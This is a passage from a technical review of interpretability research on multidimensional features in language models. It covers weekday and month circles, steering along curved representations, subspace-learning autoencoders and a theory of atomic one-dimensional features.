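The theory also implies that the circles are only the most visible part of a larger shape. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence between months falls roughly exponentially as the months get further apart. Under an ideal version of that pattern, the plane containing the circle holds at most 63% of the variance among the twelve months, and reaching 90% takes at least seven dimensions. For the seven days of the week, the plane holds at most 66%, and reaching 90% takes at least five dimensions. This agrees with Modell and colleagues' finding that the day and month circles in Mistral 7B also vary along a third dimension, which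 the usual two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

Karkada and colleagues deleted every month–month entry from the Wikipedia co-occurrence table, trained 1,000-dimensional embeddings on the rest, and still recovered the months in order around a circle, so the circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. They left out "May" because it is ambiguous. Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more often at particular times of year, and a handful of highly seasonal words was enough to reconstruct the order. On this account, the circle reflects a seasonal pattern shared by much of the vocabulary.

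This is a reason to expect curved representations of many concepts that vary continuously. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including those of musical chords. It proves that the symmetry of the co-occurrence statistics for a family of concepts determines the form of their embeddings, and recovers the circle of fifths as one example. Neither paper estimates what share of a model's features belong to such families.

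### Changing the day and the month

If the shapes can arise from word statistics alone, finding them doesn't show that the model uses them. Engels and colleagues tested whether it does with 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 of the form "Four months from January is". The prompts paired every starting day with durations of up to seven days, and every starting month with durations of up to twelve months.

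They first trained a circular probe. At a given layer, they took the activations x on the token for the starting day and kept the top five principal components, Wx. They then fitted a matrix P so that PWx was as close as possible to that day's ideal position on a circle, circle(α) = (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α is the day's number. For months, they used 12 instead of 7.

To change Monday to Thursday, they replaced the whole activation with

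x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺( circle(α′) − PWx̄ ),

where x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts, α′ is Thursday, and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which converts a position on the circle back into the five components. (They print the last term as x̄ alone, but that vector has thousands of entries and the circle has two, so they must mean the average's position in the plane.) The new activation keeps nothing specific to Monday. It is the average activation shifted to Thursday's place on the circle.

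If the model uses the circle, "Two days from Monday is" should now produce "Saturday" instead of "Wednesday". Engels and colleagues subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's score, so a negative result means the new answer scored higher. They tried every alternative for each prompt, which gave 294 experiments for days and 1,584 for months.

In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing the circular representation had almost the same effect as replacing the entire layer with activations from a prompt about the new day. The effect was clearest for weekdays and faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token and no longer uses it at its original position.

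Intervening on the circle usually worked better than swapping all five components, which is surprising because the circle's plane lies within the space they span. The swap probably did worse because it left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other copies of the old day, while the circular method averaged those copies out. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the circle carries more information than the five components.

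The probe is weak evidence of a circle. If the representations of the seven days were unrelated, they would occupy six dimensions, and five components of that space could reproduce 83% of a circle on average, with the days in any order the researcher chose. For twelve months, the figure is 45%. A model with a separate direction for each day might also respond correctly to the intervention, because the inserted point would overlap most with the direction for the right day.

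The plane found by clustering is better evidence, since neither the SAE nor the clustering used day labels. Engels and colleagues fitted a second probe inside that plane at layer 8 of Mistral 7B. Interventions with this probe gave an average score difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe, so the plane kept most of the effect. When they applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the SAE probe gave a difference of −2.32, while the ordinary probe had essentially no effect (0.029). Apparently, the ordinary probe was fitted to details of one layer and one set of prompts, and the SAE plane captured something more stable.

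They also placed activations off the circle, at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the radius. At layer 5 of Mistral 7B, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. This fits a two-dimensional representation in which angle gives the day and distance from the centre gives intensity.

GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, while guessing would give about 7 and 12. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. So a model can have a clear circle without being able to use it for this kind of calculation, as the work on word embeddings suggests.

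Even a model that does well may not calculate on the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, examined how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model's representations of the months formed a circle, but it added six to eight, the number for August, in base ten to get 14, then converted 14 to February. The components it used for the sum had periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12, and it also used them for other addition tasks.

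These results are compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues. Changing the circle changes which month the model uses as its starting month, and that would change the answer under any method of addition. The interventions show that the model gets the month from the circle, but not that it needs the months to be arranged in a circle.

### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested the shape more directly. They averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for each answer to simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages in their natural order. They then compared moving the model's activation from one value to another along the curve with moving it in a straight line.

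Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight route, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any nearby day. The table gives the average distance between the outputs on each route and the nearest output the model produces naturally.

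| Concept | Distance, curved route | Distance, straight route | Fit of optimised route to curve (R²) | Fit of straight route to curve (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The method partly guarantees the result of the first comparison. The curve passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model answers "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" there. A route through seven unrelated points in the same order would probably do the same. The straight route's failure is more informative because it shows that the space between distant days doesn't represent the days between them.

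The last two columns come from a better test. Wurgaft and colleagues specified a smooth sequence of outputs and used an optimiser to find activations that produced it. The optimiser did not have to follow the fitted curve, but its paths were much closer to the curve than a straight line was. Limiting the search to 32 leading components of the same activations would have made a close match easier, and the match for ages was only moderate. Still, this is the best evidence in these studies that the model's later layers are adapted to the curve.

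They also report that distances along the activation curve closely match distances along a similar curve fitted to the outputs, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Almost any two curves through roughly evenly spaced points in the same order would match closely. Straight-line distances are more informative because they would also correlate at about 0.98 on a flat circle with an evenly spaced output curve, but the measured values were 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months. By this late layer, the months seem to lie much further from a flat circle than the usual plots suggest.

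The curved route helped by a factor of between 2.6 and 3.0 in all four cases. Letters and ages are ordered sequences, each with one intrinsic dimension, so the benefit of following a curve can't distinguish a cycle from a bent line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives another one-dimensional example. A model had formed a prediction in the shape of a bell curve, and the researchers tried to move its centre from 300 towards 700. On a straight route the prediction became too wide by the time it reached 500, while following the curve kept its shape.

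Curvature also varies between concepts. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the ratio of distance along the data to straight-line distance and found that it depended strongly on the concept. Their nonlinear steering method had the largest advantage over a linear one where the ratio was high.

Wurgaft and colleagues studied two surfaces with two intrinsic dimensions, a 5-by-5 grid and a 9-by-9 cylinder. For the grid, they assigned an arbitrary word to each square and showed the model a long random walk across it. The model's activations formed a curved sheet, and the researchers could steer the horizontal and vertical positions separately, which suggests that the sheet may be separable. On a simple random walk over such a grid, the horizontal and vertical positions share less than 0.001 bits of information at any one moment. Any greater dependence between the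 sheet's coordinates in activation space would have to come from its bending.

Together, the steering experiments answer part of the objection from the arch effect. If the curves were by-products of word statistics that the model did not use, moving along them would affect its output no more than moving in a random direction. Tiblias and colleagues found a similar contrast with noise in Llama 3.2 3B. Adding noise to as few as two of the dimensions they had identified reduced accuracy on questions about time, while adding it to a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The noise was added at the first layer and may simply have made the date unreadable, so the result is evidence about the subspace more than about the shape of the curve.

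### How the choice of concepts affects the result

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that curved structures are ubiquitous, and they report a recognisable shape for all nine concepts they list. If these were a random sample of graded concepts, this result would imply with 95% confidence that at least 66% of such concepts have a recognisable shape. But the researchers looked for concepts that vary continuously, and some, such as days of the week, were already known to have such shapes. Bassi and Tomar's numbers show that an ordered quantity can fail to produce an orderly curve.

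The larger problem is that graded concepts may be a small part of what a model represents. Many of the features that interpretability researchers describe, such as whether a text is in French or mentions the Eiffel Tower, have no obvious range of values. A template for such a feature could vary only its presence or strength. We can therefore infer little about features in general from a high success rate on days, colours and temperatures. Similarly, in the earlier hypothetical layer, finding circles for 12 of 20 chosen concepts was compatible with a rate of 1% among all features.

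Choosing the concepts by a rule that doesn't favour curves would be more informative. A researcher could sample words from ordinary text, group each with the words that can replace it, and apply the same test to every group. Karkada and colleagues' theory suggests an easier first step: counting the groups whose co-occurrence statistics depend mainly on an underlying distance. This would estimate how many groups should form curves without examining a model. The researcher would still need a second test to distinguish bent lines from features with more than one independent quantity.

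## Methods that learn subspaces instead of single directions

Researchers who test chosen concepts can find only the multidimensional features they thought to look for, and an ordinary SAE splits such a feature into several latents that researchers then have to regroup. Several groups have tried to avoid both problems by training decompositions whose basic unit is a small subspace instead of a direction. These methods train on the same activations as an SAE and need no list of concepts. Each unit has a dimension, so counting the units with two or more dimensions looks like a direct way to measure how common multidimensional features are.

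A unit can have several dimensions for reasons unrelated to irreducible features. Several one-dimensional features may have ended up in the same unit, or the researchers may have given every unit that many dimensions in advance.

### Bilinear autoencoders

An ordinary latent responds to an activation's position along one direction. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, used latents that compute a quadratic function of the activation x instead:

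z = xᵀWx

W is a symmetric table of numbers with one row and one column for each entry of x. Any such table breaks down into perpendicular directions vⱼ (its eigenvectors), each with a weight λⱼ (its eigenvalue), so that

z = Σ λⱼ (vⱼ·x)²

The rank of W, which is the number of nonzero weights, serves as the latent's dimension. A rank-one latent responds to a single direction, whichever way the activation points along it, and a rank-two latent responds to a plane. If both weights of a rank-two latent are 1, z is the squared length of the activation's projection onto the plane, so a single latent can be equally active all the way around a circle.

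The same latent responds just as well to features that aren't circles. Every point (cos θ, sin θ) gives z = cos² θ + sin² θ = 1. Two unrelated labels that never occur together, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), also give z = 1. The rank is two in both cases, but only the circle is irreducible, because the pair of labels is a mixture. Rank therefore measures the dimension of the subspace a latent covers, not how the points are arranged inside it.

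The autoencoder also has an unusual reconstruction target, xxᵀ, which is the table of all products of two entries of x. A penalty favours latents whose activity stands out on a few tokens. Dooms and colleagues compared three versions. In the atomic version, each latent is a single building block, which multiplies two readings of the activation, (l·x)(r·x). A building block can have rank two if l and r point in different directions. In the composite version, a latent combines building blocks from a shared set of 16,384, but only 0.1% of the possible combining weights may be nonzero. With 8,192 latents, this limit leaves about 16 building blocks per latent on average, though training can give some latents more and others fewer. The quadratic version has no such limit.

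Dooms and colleagues looked at the ranks of latents on layer 18 of Alibaba's small Qwen 3.5 0.8B model. Five dimensions captured most composite latents well, but a long tail needed more. Most quadratic latents had full rank, which the researchers take to mean that low-dimensional structure "does not emerge unless explicitly required". They conclude that multidimensional geometries are "prevalent" in language models, but note that much of the structure is one-dimensional.

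That may be right, but the composite and quadratic versions describe the same layer of the same model, so the gap between them comes from the limit on the weights. The result doesn't show how much of the low-dimensional structure was already in the model and how much the limit created.

There is also a specific reason to expect latents of rank two or more even in a model whose features are all one-dimensional. Suppose an activation is the sum of two such features, x = au + bv. The autoencoder's target is then

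xxᵀ = a²uuᵀ + b²vvᵀ + ab(uvᵀ + vuᵀ).

The last term appears only when both features are active, and it has rank two. Adding a rank-two latent for a pair of features that often occur together can therefore lower the error. A token with 50 active features has 1,225 pairs of active features.

The same point weakens the evidence from reconstruction. Across the even-numbered layers of Qwen, the quadratic version had the lowest error and the atomic version the highest. Dooms and colleagues take this as a sign that composite latents capture structure that atomic ones miss. But composite latents can do anything atomic ones can, and quadratic latents can do anything composite ones can, so this order was likely whatever structure the features had.

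### What "prevalent" covers

Dooms and colleagues describe four common patterns among the composite latents. The last column of the table shows how the statistical definition of irreducibility applies to each pattern.

| Pattern | Example | Status under the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Cone | Specific years | One-dimensional, or a mixture of several lines |
| Cluster | References to the USA, with separate groups for the tokens in "U.S." | Probably a mixture, depending on the threshold |
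| Interpolation | "Drug", placed between coffee, smoking and alcohol | Possibly irreducible, or a blend of one-dimensional features |
| Subset | "In" before a time or before a place | A mixture if each group lies on its own line |

Only the interpolation pattern is a clear candidate for an irreducible feature, and it has the same alternative explanation as "very late on Monday". The result for years is surprising because years lie along a winding curve in GPT-2, whereas Dooms and colleagues describe them in Qwen as superposed linear subspaces. They also note that cone latents often contain several directions that aren't perpendicular to one another, which sounds more like several features sharing a latent than one feature with several dimensions.

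One reasonable argument for learning subspaces doesn't depend on irreducibility. Single directions discard how the points in a cluster are arranged, and that arrangement can be useful to know even if the cluster is a mixture. But a count of latents with interesting arrangements will be much higher than a count of irreducible features.

To avoid showing only the best examples, they also published the first six latents in their online viewer, after leaving out two that were active on a large share of tokens. They classify two of the six as mainly linear, four as more cluster-based, and none as a continuous curve or surface. If these were a random sample, the share of cluster-based latents could be anywhere from 22% to 96%. Clusters are the pattern most similar to the one-hot dog breeds.

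Individual latents changed a good deal between training runs. When Dooms and colleagues varied only the strength of the sparsity penalty, the latents of two autoencoders matched by 15% to 50%, while the overall subspaces matched by more than 90% at similar strengths. The distribution of ranks might still be stable, but a list of multidimensional features from one run would differ from a list from the next.

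They leave causal tests to future work. Without them, nobody knows whether Qwen uses any of these subspaces as a unit.

### Block-sparse featurizers

A block-sparse featurizer is closer to an ordinary SAE. Fel and colleagues kept the SAE's linear decoder but divided its directions into blocks of equal size b. Each active block adds a point from its own subspace to the reconstruction. The objective is

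½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks),

where x̂ is the reconstruction. A block costs λ however many of its b coordinates are in use, so a circle in a two-dimensional block costs the same as a single direction. This removes the incentive to tile the circle. The coordinates can be negative, which lets two directions cover a whole plane. Whether a block switches on depends only on the length of its list of coordinates, so no direction inside the block has a special status.

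Fel and colleagues derived this penalty by assuming that each block is either off or takes a random position in a b-dimensional ball. Under this assumption, the most probable explanation of an activation is the one that minimises the objective. Finding the exact minimum is generally too slow, so they tried three approximations. The vanilla version keeps the k blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest. The Grassmannian version does the same, but makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. The group lasso version shrinks every block towards zero and drops those that reach it. All three recovered known shapes well from artificial data.

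Reconstruction always improves with larger blocks, so the method doesn't determine the block size b by itself. To choose b, Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to describe an activation. They included the bits for identifying the active blocks, specifying the coordinates, and correcting the remaining error, plus a share of the bits for describing the dictionary. Blocks save the most bits on identifying what is active. Identifying 20 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 179 bits. If each block has six directions, an SAE with the same number of directions and active numbers needs about 1,089 bits to identify 120 active latents out of 24,576.

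On DINOv3, an image model from Meta, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest description. This is evidence that directions in the model are active in small groups, but not that the groups are irreducible features, because putting latitude and longitude in one block would save as many bits as putting the two coordinates of a circle in one block.

Fel and colleagues then measured how many of its available dimensions a block uses. Their measure, stable rank, is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. It is 1 for a line, 2 for an even circle and 3 for an even sphere. The average levelled off between two and four, even when each block had sixteen dimensions available. Among all these methods, this result is the best sign that a measured dimension can settle below the maximum allowed.

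The average stable rank doesn't show what share of features are multidimensional. The average would be three if every block had a stable rank of three, but also if half had one and the other half had five. A single quantity can also produce a high stable rank if its representation curves through several dimensions. Fel and colleagues found a block in the image model InceptionV1 that represents the orientation of a curve, which is one angle. As the angle made a full turn, the block's contribution went round once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These planes held 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance. If each plane's variance is split evenly between its two directions, the strongest direction holds 29.5% and the stable rank is about 3.4, so a block that represents only one angle can match the average for DINOv3.

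The figure also may not apply to text. Fel and colleagues suggest that the dimension they found may reflect the visual and spatial tasks DINOv3 is used for, and they suspect that block sparsity would be a poor fit for language if applied directly.

### Subspace-aware sparse autoencoders

Dalili and Mahdavi did train blocks on language models, using the same layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B as the original cluster search. Their subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) keeps a fixed number of blocks active, as the vanilla block-sparse featurizer does, and adds a penalty meant to adapt each block's rank to the feature it represents. The objective is the average over all tokens of

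‖x − x̂‖²

plus

λ Σ ‖DₖEₖ‖∗.

Block k has encoder Eₖ and decoder Dₖ, so DₖEₖ maps an activation to that block's contribution. The nuclear norm ‖·‖∗ is the sum of the map's singular values, which measure how much it scales each singular direction.

A simple case shows what the penalty does. Suppose one block is alone responsible for a direction with average squared size v over all tokens, and passes on a share c of it. The cost of that direction is

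v(1 − c)² + λc.

The best share is c = 1 − λ/(2v), or zero if v is at most λ/2. The penalty therefore removes every direction whose average size is at most λ/2, and the block's rank is the number of directions that remain.

This makes the rank depend on how often a feature is active, so the rank can change even if the model represents the feature in the same way. For example, when λ is 0.01, the threshold is 0.005. Suppose a two-dimensional feature has directions with sizes of 1 and 0.4 when it is active. If it is active on 2% of tokens, the averages are 0.02 and 0.008, and the block keeps both directions. If it is active on 1%, the averages are 0.01 and 0.004, and the block keeps only the first direction, which gives it rank one.

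Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the penalty works as intended when the data contain a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the block is wide enough and λ is small enough. Every best solution then uses one block that spans exactly the feature's subspace. Language model activations contain many features at once, a case Dalili and Mahdavi leave to later work.

Their experiment on artificial sums of features suggests that it is much harder. They created 128 features with one to eight dimensions and gave each block ten dimensions. They then measured each block's effective rank, the number of its strongest directions needed to reach 90% of the sum of its squared singular values. The penalty lowered the average effective rank from 7.1 to 4.2 for blocks matched to one-dimensional features, and from 8.1 to 7.9 for blocks matched to eight-dimensional features. Even with the penalty, a single direction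 looked like a four-dimensional feature, so on this evidence an effective rank of four in a language model would be hard to interpret.

In their main language-model experiments, Dalili and Mahdavi tested how well a single block captures a whole concept. They used 4,096 blocks for each model, with six dimensions per block for GPT-2 and eight for Mistral. For each of ten families of words, such as weekdays, countries and animals, they picked the GPT-2 block that best detected the family and used its six coordinates to predict which member was present. Accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 68.9% for up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE.

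So the blocks group together information that an SAE spreads across separate features. But six dimensions are exactly enough for a one-hot code of seven unrelated days, and a classifier could read the day from that code as well as from a circle.

A block doesn't always correspond to one concept. One GPT-2 block responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. The cluster search had found separate circles for days, months and years in the same model. Under the definition, this block is close to a mixture, since a token rarely names both a day and a month. In Mistral, one block preserved the months in a complete ring, but Dalili and Mahdavi selected eight blocks that responded to month names, and the two largest contributed 67% of the total. Counting blocks would therefore give too few temporal features in GPT-2 and perhaps too many in Mistral.

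They also ran causal tests, using prompts that repeat a sentence up to the point where a month or weekday should come next. Removing the month block's subspace from Mistral's activation at the earlier month name lowered the total probability of all month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. For weekdays, the total fell from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing the subspaces of other blocks, or random ones, changed the totals by less than two percentage points. This is good evidence that the blocks carry the concepts "month" and "weekday". The tests can't show whether the model uses the positions within a block, because they measure only the total probability of all months or all weekdays.

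### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Bilinear latents and blocks both describe an activation as a combination of several parts. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided activation space into regions instead. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, treats each activation as a draw from one region k:

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ span the region's own subspace, z is a list of independent Gaussian coordinates, and ε is noise. Training adjusts the regions to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

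Shafran and colleagues trained twelve of these mixtures on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, each with its own ten-dimensional subspace. They chose ten dimensions as a compromise between capturing variation and keeping training manageable. Because they set both the number of subspaces and their dimension, neither is a finding about the models.

The Gaussian assumption matters even more for irreducibility, because every Gaussian cloud is separable and therefore reducible under the statistical definition, whatever its dimension. If the mixture described activations perfectly, an irreducible feature could appear only in how several regions are arranged, such as seven small regions around a weekday circle.

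Larger concepts do seem to appear this way. Shafran and colleagues found that neighbouring regions often have related meanings and together cover a broader theme, such as emotions. Some regions covered a whole topic, such as films, while others covered a single word, such as "in" or "National". Increasing the number of regions raised the share of these narrow ones, by more in Gemma than in Llama, where most regions were still broad at 32,000. The number of regions per concept therefore depends on the model and the total number of regions used.

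Regions can also multiply without curved features. Fel and colleagues point out that a mixture draws each activation from one region, whereas an activation in their model is a sum of several features. Three independent yes-or-no features can produce eight combinations, and a mixture may need a region for each. Each region would then correspond to a common combination of features instead of a single feature.

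Some evidence supports the idea of local subspaces. Dalili and Mahdavi divided GPT-2 activations into 256 clusters and fitted a 16-dimensional subspace to each. Rebuilding each activation from up to 16 of these subspaces captured 84.0% of the variance in new data, compared with 74.5% for the top 256 principal components of all the data. Both methods use at most 256 dimensions per activation, but the local one can use a different set for each activation, which explains at least part of its advantage.

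Huang and Hahn (2025) partitioned activation space into orthogonal subspaces, whose dimensions can't add up to more than the dimension of the whole space. GPT-2 small's activation space has 768 dimensions, so it can be split into at most 384 subspaces of two or more dimensions. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the model represents far more features than that, so many of them must share a subspace. The number of multidimensional subspaces then depends on how the method groups features, and isn't an estimate of how many features are multidimensional.

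### The dimension allowed and the dimension found

The table compares how many dimensions each method allowed with how many it found.

| Method and data | Allowed per unit | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Composite bilinear latents, Qwen 3.5 0.8B | About 16 building blocks on average | Mostly captured by 5 |
| Quadratic bilinear latents, Qwen 3.5 0.8B | No sparsity limit | Mostly full rank |
| Block-sparse featurizers, DINOv3 | Up to 16 | 2 to 4 on average |
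| SASA, artificial one-dimensional features | 10 | 7.1 without the rank penalty, 4.2 with it |
| Mixtures of factor analyzers, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 10, set in advance |

The entries in the last column aren't directly comparable because researchers measure rank differently. Suppose a unit has six directions that hold 40%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10% of its total strength. Fel and colleagues used stable rank, which is 100/40, or 2.5. The 90% rule that Dalili and Mahdavi applied to artificial features gives 5. The online viewer by Dooms and colleagues divides the square of the summed shares by the sum of their squares, which gives about 4.2. Part of the difference between "two to four" and "five" could therefore come from the formula.

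Units with too many dimensions can also combine separate features. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* tested this in August 2026 with 128 artificial features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes. The featurizer had 256 three-dimensional blocks, twice the number of features, but some blocks still absorbed up to three separate lines. The objective doesn't discourage this because it treats a block the same whether it holds one line or three.

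Merging on this scale could badly distort an estimate of how common multidimensional features are. If all 64 lines were merged in this way, they would fill 21 blocks with three lines each and one block with a single line. If each of the 64 curved shapes had its own block, 85 of the 86 blocks in use would look multidimensional, although half of the features are lines.

The opposite error also occurred. Some curved shapes split across two blocks, usually into nearly perpendicular parts, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Each split turns one feature into two units with fewer dimensions. In the image models the same study examined, most features were spread over several blocks. Merging and splitting bias a count in different directions, and nobody knows which has the larger effect in a language model.

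*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* tested whether training would match each feature to a block of the right size, given a mix of 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional blocks. This approach failed under all four rules for choosing which blocks are active.

The plain rule keeps the blocks with the longest coordinate vectors. With this rule, most lines ended up in three-dimensional blocks and the curved features collapsed. This is unsurprising because a three-dimensional block that contains a line's direction also captures anything in its other two dimensions, so its vector is at least as long as that of a one-dimensional block for the same line.

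Dividing each length by the square root of the block's size produced the reverse problem, with too many one-dimensional blocks active. For example, a two-dimensional block containing a circle of radius 1 has length 1 at every point on the circle, which the division reduces to 1/√2, or about 0.71. Two perpendicular one-dimensional blocks in the same plane have lengths |cos θ| and |sin θ| at angle θ, and the larger of these is always at least 1/√2. One of the one-dimensional blocks therefore always scores at least as high as the two-dimensional block.

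Subtracting a penalty for each dimension before the comparison didn't work either, nor did replacing the fixed number of active blocks with learned thresholds and a penalty on activity. The study reports that a correct assignment of features to blocks would have given a lower loss than equal-sized blocks, so the objective favors the correct assignment to some extent. Training doesn't reach it because features settle into blocks in the first few passes through the data, and moving one later would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it. A better training procedure might solve this. For now, the sizes of learned blocks aren't a reliable measure of the dimensions of features, even in artificial data where those dimensions are known.

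Examining the points inside each block would be more informative than counting its dimensions. In the simpler version of the artificial data, exactly four of the 128 features are active at a time, chosen independently. If a block holds three one-dimensional features, exactly one is active on 97.6% of the inputs that involve the block, so nearly all of the block's points lie on one of three axes. The mixture index would easily detect such a block. Computing the separability and mixture indices for every block of a language-model featurizer would keep the broad coverage of these methods and also test for irreducibility, though the count would still depend on the choice of threshold.

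## Whether one-dimensional features can explain the same shapes

Cluster searches, template studies and learned subspaces can find a ring or a curve without showing that it is a single feature. The points might come from several one-dimensional features whose directions or activity follow a meaningful order. If so, the weekday circle is real but shouldn't be counted as an irreducible feature.

### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

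Interpretability researchers have debated a hypothetical model that shows how one-dimensional features could produce the same shapes. The model has a thousand one-dimensional features, one for each of a thousand animals, and each is rarely active. Their directions all lie in a fifty-dimensional subspace whose axes stand for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. Each animal's direction is a fixed combination of these attributes, so animals with similar attributes have directions that lie close together.

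An activation a in this subspace can be written as a sum over animals or as a sum over attributes:

a = Σ cᵢfᵢ = Σ sⱼgⱼ

Here cᵢ and fᵢ are the strength and direction of animal i, and sⱼ and gⱼ are the strength and direction of attribute j. Each sum gives the whole activation, so a dictionary that listed all 1,050 features at full strength would count everything twice.

Later layers can read both kinds of feature. One part of the model might use the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while another uses the size direction, which also applies to houses and economies. Fitting 1,000 animal directions into fifty dimensions causes little interference. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.14, and the closest of the 999 other animals would have a cosine of only about 0.43 with the elephant, so a threshold above that picks out elephants.

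The example shows that meaningful geometry can arise without any irreducible multidimensional feature, since every feature in it is a single number that the model reads along a single direction. It also shows that the features a model uses need not form one dictionary. It doesn't show that real models work this way. Some researchers object that the elephant isn't a feature in its own right, because the model can't represent an elephant apart from its usual attributes. The reply is that some circuits respond to exactly that combination of attributes, and describing them through fifty separate attributes would be needlessly long.

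The weekday circle could be a small version of the same thing. Suppose a model places seven one-dimensional day features at equal angles in a plane. On a Monday token, the activation's dot product is 1 with the Monday direction and 0.62 with those for Sunday and Tuesday, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates Monday. Researchers could describe the same activations as seven day features, two features for the axes of the plane, or a single two-dimensional feature, so they can't tell which description is right by studying the cloud of points.

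### Why the days are in order

A list of seven day features doesn't explain why the Tuesday feature lies next to the Monday feature. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a 2024 Apollo Research post by Jake Mendel, bases its argument on this omission. Suppose an explanation of an activation space lists what every feature means and allows any nearly perpendicular directions. Someone could use it to build a copy in which the same features are active on the same texts. They would have no reason to put Monday and Tuesday side by side, though, and a layer that relied on the order would stop working.

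Maps of SAE decoder directions show related latents grouped in elaborate patterns, which the usual account of superposition doesn't predict. In that account, directions overlap only because there isn't room for all of them to be perpendicular, so the overlaps should carry no meaning beyond correlations between features. Mendel concludes that the day and month circles are probably typical. Researchers saw them first because a circle fits on a flat plot, and because earlier work on small networks trained to do modular addition had led them to look for circles.

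That explains why researchers would find circles first, but it doesn't show how many other shapes there are. Researchers who searched only where shapes are easiest to find would find a few circles even if no other shapes existed. The grouping of latents is better evidence of structure, but a group of related one-dimensional features would also produce it.

The post also leaves open an explanation that specifies the correlations between features as well as their meanings. If the correlations were enough to determine how the features are arranged, explaining the order of the days would not require a multidimensional feature. Shi and colleagues raised this possibility when they compressed twelve correlated features and obtained a ring.

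### The atomic theory

Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg of Cornell University turned the one-dimensional view into a mathematical theory in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, published in 2026. They postulate that a model's representation of any input x has the form

f(x) = Az(x),

where the columns of A are the directions of M "atomic" features and z(x) lists their strengths. No strength is negative, and at most K of them are above zero on any input. The directions must also satisfy

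‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ above zero and every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. This guarantees that two different sets of strengths never produce the same representation.

The second condition makes any 2K directions linearly independent. Three directions in one plane are never independent, so seven day features can't lie exactly in a plane if K is two or more. A thousand animals can't share fifty dimensions if K is 26 or more, and the Cornell researchers trained SAEs with 32 to 128 active latents. Their theory is therefore an alternative to the animal example. It requires each day to have a substantially distinct direction, so any low-dimensional shape has to come from the pattern of activity.

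Their uniqueness theorem compares the atomic dictionary with any other dictionary that meets the same condition and reproduces every representation exactly. The other dictionary must be the same one with its features renumbered if any of the following holds:

- it has M features and uses up to K at a time;
- it uses fewer than K at a time;
- it has fewer than M features and uses fewer than 2K at a time.

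A smaller dictionary therefore has to use at least twice as many features on some inputs. The researchers illustrate this with a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree alone, that person needs a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", so the new word saves nothing.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are "rich", meaning that every set of K features occurs, with strengths so varied that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains them all. Ordinary text is unlikely to supply every combination. Taken literally, the assumption fails for any model with finitely many possible inputs, for the same reason that every feature is reducible under the strict definition of irreducibility.

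A continuous circle also breaks it. Suppose a feature traces a circle and has a constant component in a third direction, like the shared intensity direction in GPT-2's weekday cluster. Three one-dimensional features can reproduce it exactly:

(cos θ, sin θ, 1) = Σ ⅓(1 + cos(θ − φ)) · (2 cos φ, 2 sin φ, 1), with φ = 0°, 120° and 240°

The strengths are never negative, and the cosine between any two of the directions is only −0.2, so the postulate can hold. But adding any fixed angle to all three values of φ gives another set that works just as well. Uniqueness fails because the inputs aren't rich, which would require some on which only one of the three features is active, and the circle has none. Finding an exact, sparse, one-dimensional code for a model therefore wouldn't establish that the model has no circles.

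### Persistent and shared latents

Nobody can check the postulate directly, because the atoms are unknown. The Cornell researchers instead derived a "recovery principle" for SAEs that are too small to hold every atom. If pᵢ is the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and T(m) is the sum of these shares for every atom after the m most common, a well-trained SAE with m latents should recover every atom for which

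pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C is a constant. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common atoms that smaller ones found and add rarer ones.

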